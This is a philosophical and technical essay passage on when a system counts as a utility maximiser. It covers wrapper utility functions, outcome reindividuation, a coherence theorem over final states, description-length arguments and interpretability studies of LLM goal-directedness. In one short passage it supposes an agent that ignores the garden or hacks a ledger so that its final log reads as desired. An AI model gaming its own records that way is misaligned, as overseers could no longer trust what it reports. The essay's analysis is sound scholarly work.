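In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two otherwise meaningless zones. They then switched the pattern off and let the model choose between the zones. The pattern shifted the choice in proportion to its strength, even when the visible text was the same in every condition, so the model must have been using its stored record of earlier processing. When they gave a model tools to alter its own activations, it regularly removed a negative pattern but didn't tend to add a positive one. They leave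 open whether any experience accompanies these states.

Other edits have weaker effects. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), researchers added multiples of a "pleasure minus pain" pattern to one layer of a model. Multiples between −2 and 2 had almost no effect on which of two options the model leaned towards, and only much larger ones shifted it. The whole-history planner's choice likewise stayed the same after any edit that left the new utility below 8. An extreme edit shows that a pattern *can* move a choice, but not that it normally does.

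*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three properties. Information is *available* if the network encodes it, *recruited* if the network uses it spontaneously when choosing, and *susceptible* if changing it can change the decision. In one model, Qwen2.5 base, information about incentives was available but only weakly recruited, and manually amplifying it still changed the decision. O's labels have all three properties, because the program stores them, reads them every time and responds to edits, but they only relay A's choice. So a pattern in a network could have all three properties even if the network had made its decision at an earlier stage.

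A researcher can test this by altering the earlier stage. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) does this with models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether to use a software tool. It looks for a signal of the decision before the reasoning begins, suppresses or injects that signal, and examines how the written reasoning changes. If the reasons change to fit an injected decision, they resemble the wrapper's labels, which would move to *drain* if someone made the copy of A return "drain".

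*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of behaviour with internal states. In the experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, was given a whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. There were ten random grids for each combination of size and openness, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

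The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

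The researchers then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. The researchers used its predictions to reconstruct the grid as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed grid.

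This evidence is useful because it can distinguish a system that isn't pursuing the goal from one that is pursuing it with poor information, which is often impossible from behaviour alone. However, averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one, so the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than its supposed beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

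They could also decode some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a second probe identified its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the probe identified the next move only 41.5% of the time but was better at predicting longer sequences. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

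The edit test gave a less clear result. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they edited every layer at once, at the positions of the grid text or just before the model's answer. Editing single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect on the moves. Arghal and colleagues therefore say that the causal links still need to be established.

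Decoding alone would not reveal that an agent is a wrapper. A probe trained on the label-after version's memory would recover its utilities perfectly, and every action would be optimal according to them. The wrapper would score better than GPT-OSS-20B on both counts, although its utilities only relay a choice. The study also looked for a map and a plan, not a utility function. The prompt stated the model's goal, and an agent trying to avoid that goal would also need an accurate map of the goal's position.

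Reading goals from activations raises a deeper worry. A standard way to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm is to match the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the matching rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Jørgensen and colleagues noted the same problem with unrestricted utility functions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes depend on what the internal states mean. That conclusion seems too strong for a system like O. A programmer who crosses the hoses or deletes a line will see the same result whatever she thinks the numbers mean, although she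 has to decide which numbers to call utilities before she can edit them.

### Goals that are written down nowhere

The edit, deletion, origin and swap tests all require utilities that someone can locate. Daniel Dennett gave an example of a goal that nobody could locate. The designer of a chess program complained about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the rival's queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program amounted to an instruction or a goal to bring the queen out early.

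*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. The program might consider its pieces in order, starting with the least valuable, and go to the next piece whenever it finds no acceptable move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will run through the other pieces and reach the queen too soon. Or it might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this second case the goal is really the opponent's.

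In another case, the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins argues that the program still doesn't *believe* that it should deploy the queen early, though the programmer may have believed this. The program carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band carries out the rule "if pulled, stretch". For the program to have the belief, it would have to be able to reason with it and revise it in response to evidence.

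The absence of stored utilities doesn't show that an agent has no goals. Tyler had said that a thermostat has utilities, so Kennaway could fairly ask where they were, but failing to find them wouldn't settle whether the thermostat had a purpose. Kennaway himself identified purposes by disturbing a quantity and seeing whether the system restored it, which doesn't require stored utilities.

Similar experiments could show why the program in Dennett's case brings its queen out. An opponent could block the queen's way out and see whether the program uses moves to clear a path, as it would if getting the queen out were one of its goals. If bad tactics are the cause, the queen will stay on its starting square when the opponent leaves the knights alone.

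If someone wraps this chess program, O will write a 1 beside every early queen move. Those 1s are explicit, and editing one would change the move. But a player who wants to know when the queen will come out and how to trap it would learn much more from the order in which the copy considers its pieces.

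## What a utility function is allowed to assign value to

Some critics of the wrapper objected that O assigns utilities to actions, whereas utilities belong to outcomes. This objection doesn't depend on how O works inside. Kennaway agreed, saying that the outcome an agent perceives is what matters to it, and that the actions leading to that outcome have no utility of their own.

Tyler answered that actions produce outcomes, so an action's utility also belongs to its outcome. But this doesn't give outcomes stable utilities. When the soil is dry, the garden controller waters it. Watering scores 1 and leads to wet soil, so wet soil gets a utility of 1. One step later the controller drains the wet bed, and now dry soil gets the 1.

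The critics' complaint is too strong, though. Many people care whether they have lied, regardless of the consequences, and we don't conclude that they have no preferences. If something is wrong with O's utilities, the problem must be more specific than the fact that they assign value to actions.

### Four domains for one garden

Suppose that watering always makes the bed wet, draining always makes it dry, and waiting leaves it unchanged. The controller has a reading from the start, so it waters whenever the soil is dry and drains whenever it is wet. The table lists four domains and a goal that each can express. The last column gives a function that ranks the controller's behaviour above the alternatives, if there is one.

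| Domain | A goal it can express | Function that favours the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, given the history so far | Water dry soil, whatever comes of it | 1 for the controller's action, 0 for the others |
| Complete histories | Let the bed dry out between waterings | 1 if every action matches the controller's, 0 otherwise |
| Soil states, scored at every step | Keep the bed wet for as many steps as possible | None |
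| Final soil states | Have wet soil on the last day | None |

The first domain has to include the history, because if *water* and *drain* each had a fixed score, a maximiser would never have a reason to switch between them.

The last two rows fail because the controller reverses the state of the soil at the last step. It turns a dry bed wet when it could have left it dry, so wet soil must be worth at least as much as dry soil. It also turns a wet bed dry, so the reverse also holds and the two must be worth the same. The last step then makes no difference to utility, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. The only function left gives wet and dry soil the same number, and a constant function like this fits any behaviour, even that of a rock.

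Complete histories are the widest of these domains. A utility function over histories can express a preference for wet soil on the last day by ignoring everything except the last reading. But a function of the last reading alone can't express a preference about how the soil became wet, because different histories can end with the same reading.

### A machine that goes round in a circle

One of Tyler's critics described a machine with a three-state memory that always goes from red to green, from green to amber, and from amber back to red, as the states are called here. The critic said that the machine's choices depend only on its state but don't maximise any function of that state.

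If the machine moves to whichever state it values most, then its cycle from red to green to amber and back to red requires green to be worth more than red, amber more than green, and red more than amber. Red would then have to be worth more than itself, which is impossible. If ties are allowed, all three states must have equal value, and the machine has no reason to move.

A defender of the wrapper replied with utilities that depend on the current state:

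| Current state | Utility of red | Utility of green | Utility of amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Amber | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that reads the row for its current state and moves to the state with the highest number goes round in the required circle. The nine numbers form a single fixed function if its domain is pairs of states, the one the machine is leaving and the one it is entering. The critic objected that the numbers were at best expected utilities, not a utility function. The objection is understandable, since green is worth 1 in one row and 0 in another. The critic had correctly shown that no ranking of the three states produces the circle, which is compatible with the defender's proof that a ranking of the nine pairs does.

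Dewey's version avoids the difficulty differently, by assigning value to interaction histories. A history only gets longer, so the history at red after one trip round the circle differs from the history at red at the start, and the two can have different values. A machine that remembers only its current state can't distinguish them.

A circle can also come from a sensible goal. A night watchman walks from the gate to the yard to the kitchen and back to the gate, all night. He wants to have checked every place recently, so the best place to go next is the one he visited longest ago. His preference is about histories rather than places. There is evidence for it besides the circle itself, because he would skip the yard if a colleague had just checked it, whereas the traffic light would carry on as before.

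### A machine that refuses every offer

The same critic had already tried another example, BartlebyBot, named after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers requests with "I would prefer not to". The robot gives that answer to everything. Suppose someone offers to change a robot's memory and sensory inputs to a state with higher utility than its present one, and threatens to reset it if it refuses. The critic argued that if every agent maximised a function of its memory and inputs, every agent would accept, but BartlebyBot refuses.

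The defender replied that the robot might not believe the offer, so the critic added enough evidence to convince it. The defender then pointed out that BartlebyBot ignores all evidence, and asked why a utility-maximising model of it should have to do otherwise. The critic eventually accepted that an agent could refuse if everything had a utility of 1.

The critic's first claim was nearly right, and two offers can make it precise. Suppose BartlebyBot maximises some function of its resulting memory, and an engineer can put it into either of two memory states, *x* and *y*. On Monday she offers *x* if it accepts and *y* if it refuses. It refuses and gets *y*, so *y* must be worth at least as much as *x*. On Tuesday she swaps the two. It refuses again and gets *x*, so *x* must be worth at least as much as *y*. The two states must therefore have equal value, and she can repeat the experiment with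 every other pair. So the function must be constant, which means accepting would have been just as good.

If the utility function assigns values to actions, there is no puzzle. BartlebyBot's wrapper assigns 1 to refusing and 0 to accepting, and no offer can change its choice because the states on offer have no utilities.

The defender also argued that restricting utility functions to memory and inputs loses nothing, since an agent has no other information and any function of the outside world it could calculate must correspond to a function of what it has stored. This is true of the calculation, but agents that calculate with the same stored information can still have different goals. Suppose a technician offers to rewrite a planner's records so that they read "wet", while leaving the bed dry. A planner that scores its future records will accept, but one that uses its records to predict the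 soil, and scores the soil, will refuse because it predicts that the bed will stay dry. The critic thought that, for designing a good AI, a utility function should be about the external world. This case is a good reason to design one that way, but not to deny that the planner that scores its records is maximising something.

### Describing outcomes more finely

The defender's reply about the circle works by splitting *green* into "green, coming from red" and "green, coming from amber". Philosophers call this reindividuation, and John Broome argued in the early 1990s that unless it is limited, decision theory rules nothing out.

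His main example is Maurice, whose case Filipović (2024) describes in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, yet he seems reasonable enough. The usual solution is to count staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. He then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice, so his preferences are no longer circular.

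But if we can always split options this way, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences. If someone prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, we can split *x* into "*x* when the alternative is *y*" and "*x* when the alternative is *z*", and put the first at the top of the list and the second at the bottom. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has peculiar feelings about which shares are offered together. Splitting Fiat in two makes Herb's preferences as consistent as Maurice's.

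Decision theorists had noticed the danger earlier, when discussing Allais's choices between gambles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those choices can be made consistent with expected utility by treating "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that this flexibility meant "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, add that people who use the strategy often apply it only where it helps. If regret counts, it should also count when someone takes the certain $2,400 and then sees a ticket drawn that would have paid $2,500. They also object that the axiom the choices seemed to violate survives only because it no longer applies to them.

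In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used the problem against moderate Humeans, who think that no single preference is irrational, however strange, but that some combinations of preferences are. He argued that they can't keep this position, because to stop transitivity from becoming empty they have to accept that some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference, and that means criticising single preferences.

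He offered two ways to impose the limit. The first treats two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes that don't differ in such a way.

Two summers could have the same soil, plants and water bill, but in one of them the controller once watered when A would have waited. O's utility function gives that summer 0 and the other 1. It is hard to see why a mismatch with A's program should by itself make a summer worse. If it doesn't, the two summers are a single outcome under Broome's first rule, and O's function isn't a function over outcomes, because it gives one outcome two numbers. Under the second rule, O may distinguish the summers but must give them the same number. Maurice, by contrast, may count cowardice,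 because Broome thinks staying at home is a worse outcome if it really would be cowardly.

This is the best version of the critics' complaint about O, but it has two difficulties. First, Filipović argues that nobody has a clear way to say which differences count. Suppose Maurice rejects the mountains, stays at home and feels silly watching a documentary about mountains. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, Herb's feelings about Fiat may be good enough too. If it isn't, Maurice could fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Second, Broome's limit is about which preferences are *rational*. Someone who spends her life collecting bottle tops for no reason may be irrational, but she is still pursuing bottle tops. Similarly, O could have silly utilities by Broome's rules and still maximise them.

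### Asking what the agent cares about

Other philosophers have looked for the limit in the agent instead of in what it is rational to want. In 1996, James Dreier proposed asking about choices that Maurice could never face. Maurice's new list ranks home without cowardice above the mountains, so he should prefer it. He can't actually choose between the two, because staying home is cowardly whenever the mountains are on offer. But he can imagine that staying home wouldn't be cowardly and ask himself which he would prefer. If he would still choose the mountains, his preferences really are circular.

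Dreier's test makes transitivity a real constraint on Maurice, but Filipović replies that Herb can pass the test by having equally peculiar imaginary preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that one imaginary preference is neither necessary nor sufficient. He invents Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle for a different reason. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she prefers Rome to the mountains. But when she could have stayed at home, going to Rome makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her reason concerns Rome, so her choices seem justified even if she would not prefer home to the mountains in any imagined case.

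Mamou answers that decision theory should start from a description that already contains everything that matters to the agent. If Maurice cares about cowardice, the description already includes it, so he can't add it later to escape a contradiction. Filipović points out that this doesn't exclude Herb, who does care which options he is offered together. He suggests giving up fine-grained descriptions instead and accepting that transitivity is required in only some areas of choice.

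Dreier and Mamou both need facts about the agent that its choices don't supply, and this matters more for the wrapper than whether Herb is rational. Dreier can ask Maurice what he would prefer if cowardice weren't an issue, but the garden controller has no way to consider whether it would prefer a matching history to a mismatched one with healthier plants. Dreier makes a similar point in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, where he says that an agent doesn't necessarily have an unusual preference just because adding it could explain the agent's choices. So Mamou's rule wouldn't let us write "matches A" into the controller's outcomes unless we had some reason to think that matching mattered to it. O is different because its whole-history version does use the distinction when it plans.

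One can also accept that expected utility theory forbids nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which the theory is a way to organise a description of what agents want and believe, rather than a standard they pass or fail. Tyler could easily adopt this view, but he would then have to give up the idea that we discover something about an agent when we call it a utility maximiser.

### A theorem about final states

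A different approach is to fix the domain first and then see which agents maximise utility over it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) does this for final states. Wentworth and Lorell were answering the common criticism that anything can be modelled as a utility maximiser. They think this criticism misses the point, because what matters is whether a system maximises utility over some *specific* things.

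Their setting is a deterministic Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts, and the state and action together determine the next state. The agent's policy can depend on the state and the time. The utility function assigns value only to the state at the final time *T*.

Write V(S, T) for the value of ending in state S. The value of being in S at an earlier time is the best final value that the agent can still reach from there:

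V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell set that case aside as trivial. They prove that some policies are optimal only in this case, and that these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

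Suppose a courier robot enters a building by the front door or the side door. From either door it can reach the lift or the stairs. The lift leads to the roof or the street, and the stairs lead to the cellar or the street. The robot's policy is to take the lift from the front door and the stairs from the side door, and then to avoid the street.

1. From the front door the robot chooses the lift over the stairs, so the lift must be worth at least as much as the stairs.
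2. From the side door it chooses the stairs over the lift, so the stairs must be worth at least as much as the lift. The two are equal.
3. The value of the lift is the value of the final state that an optimal robot reaches from it, which is the roof. The value of the stairs is likewise the value of the cellar.
4. So the roof and the cellar must have the same value.

The street is not part of this chain. If the roof and the cellar have utility 1 and the street has utility 0, the whole policy is optimal, so the robot could be maximising a non-trivial utility function.

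Now add a loading bay, from which the robot can reach the roof or the street at the last step, and suppose it chooses the street. From the lift it chooses the roof over the street, so the roof and the street must also have equal value. All three final states are now equal, and only trivial values fit the policy. A longer cycle of choices, like the traffic light's, has the same effect as a direct reversal.

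Conversely, suppose the chains don't connect every final state. Then the final states fall into two or more groups, with equal values inside each group. The policy's choices between groups can't form a cycle, since a cycle would have merged the groups. We can therefore rank the groups in an order that agrees with the choices and assign higher values to higher-ranked groups. The policy is optimal for those values.

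Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a policy that never changes state, although it could move to any other. It stays wherever it starts, so every state must be at least as good as every other. The policy is like BartlebyBot, except that it turns down places instead of memories.

The garden controller and a thermostat can both be placed in a wrapper that assigns 1s and 0s, but by the theorem, only the thermostat's behaviour can fit a non-trivial ranking of final states. The garden controller's behaviour cannot, because it makes dry soil wet and wet soil dry. If the room warms by one degree a step with the heating on and cools by one degree a step with it off, the thermostat's rule is optimal for a final value that falls by one for each degree away from 20°C.

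The result also holds approximately if the agent makes small mistakes. If a policy only has to come within a small ε of the best value it could get, then a reversed choice between two states shows that their values differ by at most ε, rather than that they are exactly equal. Uncertainty is a more serious gap, because the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, and the theorem doesn't derive probabilities, which a full theory of expected utility would have to do.

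### When the final state keeps a record

The theorem depends on there being no rewards along the way. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if one can reward each step freely, any policy can be made optimal by rewarding the agent enough for what it was going to do anyway. The label-after version's scoring rule does this. Wentworth and Lorell allow occasional rewards, provided there are long stretches without any, because the theorem can rule anything out only in those stretches.

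But if the state includes a record of past actions, a utility function over final states can reintroduce the rewards. Suppose the garden controller starts with dry soil and runs for three steps, and the state includes a log of its actions. There are 27 possible logs. A function over final states can assign 1 to any state whose log reads *water, drain, water* and 0 to all the others, and the controller's behaviour is optimal for that function. This is Dewey's utility function with the history moved into the final state.

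One commenter on the post worked through a similar case, in which a robot chooses one prize room from the front door and another from the side door. If the state doesn't record which door it used, the two rooms must have equal value. If the state does record it, a bonus of 3 for having gone straight on makes the robot's behaviour optimal. As the commenter recognised, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem compares what an agent does when it faces the same choice twice, which never happens if every state contains its own past. The theorem therefore rules out no behaviour when no two paths lead to the same state.

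Another commenter described this as a condition that the post had left out. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths join, there is at most one way to reach each final state. Whatever path the agent takes, one can then say that it took that path because it wanted to end up where it did. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct.

Paths in the real world may never meet if states are described in full physical detail. The commenter suggested that a preference for never using one's little finger might be equivalent to an absurdly long condition on the speeds of air molecules in 2050, but regarded this as an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result. Wentworth added that the theorem assumes an agent that sees the entire state, and no real agent sees every molecule. This seems a fair reply for ordinary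 purposes, although it means that whether an agent passes the theorem's test depends on how much detail the modeller includes. The garden controller fails if the only states are *wet* and *dry*, but passes if the state includes a log.

A controller may also be able to edit a log, which it can't do to a history. A planner that values the final log could then ignore the garden for two steps and write *water, drain, water* at the end. A planner that values the actions themselves would gain nothing by this. The commenter made the same point about an agent that cares what a ledger contains on 1 January 2050, which could do as it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. The commenter thought that if nobody could ever alter the ledger, it would be better to describe the agent as having preferences about the whole path, with the ledger as a way of implementing them.

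### Whether limiting the domain assumes the conclusion

A reader of the post accused it of assuming its conclusion. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's start from preferences and derive a utility function, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start by assigning values to final states and assume that the agent is trying to maximise them.

The charge is right about the order but mistakes what the theorem is for. The theorem is a test that a policy can fail, as the garden controller does, not an argument that agents have goals about final states. Using it to show that a particular system *is* a maximiser of this kind requires a separate argument that the system's efforts are directed at the distant future. Wentworth thinks that making and carrying out long-term plans requires this, while the functions that fit most systems concern only the near future and things close to the system.

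The same reader also argued that unless we limit a system's goals to some interesting set of resources, we can redescribe any short-sighted maximiser as a far-sighted one. Wentworth replied that the theorem needs only a notion of space and time, not of resources, to distinguish what is near the agent from what is far away. The reader then objected more generally that we can take any system, find its effects on some distant region, and choose a description of that region under which the system was optimising for those effects. The reader concluded that a system is an optimiser only relative to a choice of description.

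Each of them is partly right. If we watch the garden controller once and the bed ends up wet, we can always say that it wanted a wet bed. But a policy covers every starting point, and from another start the bed ends up dry. If the only final states are *wet* and *dry*, no choice of values makes the controller's policy better than its alternatives. The reader's objection works again if we may also choose what counts as a state. So besides a distinction between near and far, the theorem needs someone to decide which differences between final states to record, which is Broome's problem in another setting.

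### Reasonable utility functions

The usual defence of such limits is that people's preferences are limited. A question on LessWrong, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …*, starts from the observation that when we call people more or less rational, we don't consider every possible utility function. If someone says she wants to win a chess tournament but gets drunk on the morning of the first game, we don't decide that she must have wanted to play chess drunk, because what she told us limits the functions we consider.

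The question's author rejects several ways to make this exact. Counting how many of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms an agent obeys gives too few grades. Measuring the money it loses by breaking them doesn't work, because one can always describe a loss as money spent on something the agent wanted. Limiting how complicated the function may be raises separate questions. The author prefers to require that preferences stay the same over time and don't change with tiny disturbances. This rules out, for example, someone who wants a red apple in odd-numbered hours and a green one in even-numbered hours, and so will pay to swap them all day.

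Requiring stability over time doesn't exclude the wrapper. The garden controller follows the same rule every day of the year, so a function that scores its actions by the soil reading never changes. The author acknowledges this problem with the example of a chess program whose utility function is a table of the move it prefers in each position. The requirement about small disturbances is better at excluding the wrapper. The thermostat's wrapper gives *heating on* a score of 1 at 19.99°C and 0 at 20°C, while the score that peaks at 20°C hardly changes between those temperatures. Both functions fit the thermostat, but only the smooth one is robust in this sense. However, many human preferences also change abruptly at a threshold, such as wanting to arrive before the train leaves.

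A commenter objected to the apples example. People want food at some times and not at others, and restaurants aren't exploiting them by selling them lunch every day. The commenter had cherries, plums and oranges at home and tended to choose whichever they hadn't eaten lately. Asking which of the three they preferred would be a mistake, because the preference wasn't about kinds of fruit. Wentworth replied on the same page that "reasonable" should mean caring about some future state of the world, but the fruit bowl doesn't fit that definition very well either. The commenter wanted variety, which is a property of a history, because next month's empty bowl will look the same whether or not the fruit was eaten in a varied order.

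A rule that allowed only preferences over final states would exclude promises, variety and Maurice's dislike of cowardice. People's preferences are instead limited by evidence about what each person cares about, and some of that evidence is available before she acts. A gardener might say in the spring that she wants her bed to dry out between waterings. She would then have a utility function over histories, much as O does, and anyone who saw her water a wet bed in July could tell that she had gone against it. The controller can't go against its wrapper's function, because that function assigns a 1 to whatever the controller does.

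## Whether the utility description is simpler than the agent

Another way to deal with contrived utility functions is to penalise their length. On this proposal, a system is a utility maximiser to the extent that a description of what it maximises is shorter than a description of what it does in each situation. "She wants to win at chess" is short and helps to predict thousands of moves, which would take much longer to list. The proposal allows the wrapper's utility function, but the copy of A inside it counts towards its length.

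### Tyler's constant and the file format

Tyler claimed that a utility-based description of an agent is at most slightly longer than the shortest description of any kind, because one can put a wrapper around the shortest description. He was right. The label-after version adds the same lines whether A is a thermostat or a chess grandmaster. If those lines take 100 bits, a utility-based description never has to be more than 100 bits longer than A's shortest program.

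The critic who compared the wrapper to a new file format accepted the number but thought it counted against Tyler, because a format that saves no space needs some other advantage. A small limit on the extra length is enough to answer people who think utility-based models must be unwieldy. ZIP files have a similar limit, which is useful but doesn't show that a file has been compressed. When a compression program can't make a file smaller, it can store the file unchanged behind a short header, so the archive is never much longer than the original.

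Tyler came close to accepting the critic's standard. He pointed out that a giant table of responses can also model any agent, and said that utility functions had the potential advantage of being more concise. The wrapper's function is never more concise, because it always contains A's program or something equivalent.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a robot moves around a room of 32 × 32 squares, one square at a time, in one of four directions. An observer who already has a map of the walls wants to record which way the robot goes from each square. Each direction takes 2 bits to specify, so a table for all 1,024 squares takes 2,048 bits.

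If someone filled in the robot's table at random, the observer will probably find no shorter description of it. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible tables but fewer than 2²⁰³⁸ descriptions shorter than 2,038 bits, so fewer than one table in 1,024 has a description that saves more than 10 bits. This limit applies to every kind of description, including those that mention utilities.

Now suppose the robot always takes a shortest route to its charger and breaks ties in a fixed order. Specifying the charger's square takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A program that finds the best move towards any given square might take another 500 bits.

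| Robot | Table of moves | Wrapper around the table | Best goal plus planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2,048 bits | 2,148 bits | Almost certainly no shorter than 2,038 bits |
| Shortest route to the charger | 2,048 bits | 2,148 bits | 510 bits |

In a room of 64 × 64 squares, the table would take 8,192 bits, but the goal and planner would take 512. So the proposal seems to classify both robots correctly, and in both cases the wrapper is the longest description.

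### The planner is also a program

But the 510-bit description is itself a program that gives the robot's move from every square, so it describes the robot's agent function in 510 bits.

Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that produces something its *Kolmogorov complexity*, or K. For any utility function U that an agent maximises, a planner can work out the agent's moves from U, so

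K(agent function) ≤ K(U) + the length of the planner.

The wrapper gives a limit in the other direction. There is always some U, namely the wrapper's, for which

K(U) ≤ K(agent function) + the length of the wrapper's extra lines.

For every agent, the lengths of the shortest utility description and the shortest program therefore differ by at most a constant. If any program can serve as a description of the agent function, a utility description never saves more than that constant. The charger robot's saving of 1,538 bits came from comparing its goal with a table rather than with a program.

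To keep the proposal, one has to either limit the descriptions that compete with the utility function or measure complexity by running time as well as length. Looking up a move in a table takes one step, whereas planning a route could take thousands.

A definition of goal-directed intelligence from an online discussion of AI alignment uses a limit of the first kind. Relative to a utility function, an agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* bits if every policy that does as well as the agent's takes at least *g* more bits to describe than the utility function and the agent's initial beliefs together. A reader asked whether one could get around this with a utility function that rewards the agent for doing exactly what its policy specifies. The person who proposed the definition replied that such a function is about as long as the policy, so *g* is about 0. On this definition the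 wrapper's overhead has to be well below zero, whereas Tyler thought a small overhead was enough. An overhead below zero is possible only because the policies being compared have to run on machines with finite memory. Otherwise the planner itself would be a short policy that does as well as the agent's.

Another participant in these discussions pointed out that a robot that always goes north has an extremely short agent function, but that it would be odd to call it goal-directed for that reason. The goal has to make the description shorter, and this robot's two-bit rule, "go north", is already so short that a goal can't shorten it.

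### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues express the comparison as a probability. They suppose that an observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs. They call the system a *device* if she explains it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if she explains it by what it optimises.

1. List a family of devices and give each a prior weight. Each device assigns some probability to the outputs that the observer saw. The weighted average of these probabilities is M_d.
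2. List a family of goals and give each a prior weight. For each goal, work out the best actions in the environment, and suppose that an agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over the possible values of ε and over the goals to get M_g.
3. Give the two families equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

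In the most general version, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

They tried a simpler version in a simulated grid world, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its own last move and the kind of square in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of square, there are 24 combinations. A device that doesn't act at random has one of four moves set for each combination, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such devices. An agent has only four possible goals, which are to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon.

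The table gives −ln of the probability that each family assigned to a path. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
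| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also attributes the slow route to the blue balloon to an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The result for random movement is less informative than it looks, because both families did worse than guessing each of the 100 moves with a probability of one in four, which would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63. The method can only choose between the two families, so it selected the one with the slightly better score.

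Because the method uses only behaviour, it gives O the same probability of being an agent as A. The wrapper's utility function isn't a problem in the grid world, since it isn't one of the four goals. But Orseau and colleagues suggest a universal version, which considers every computable reward function and favours short ones. For each device with a program of ℓ bits, this version includes a utility function of about ℓ + 100 bits that gives 1 to whatever the device does. So agents can explain anything that devices can, with a fixed penalty (plus a small one for ε). Devices can also explain anything that agents can, because the set of all programs includes planners. The odds therefore can't move far beyond these penalties, however long the observer watches.

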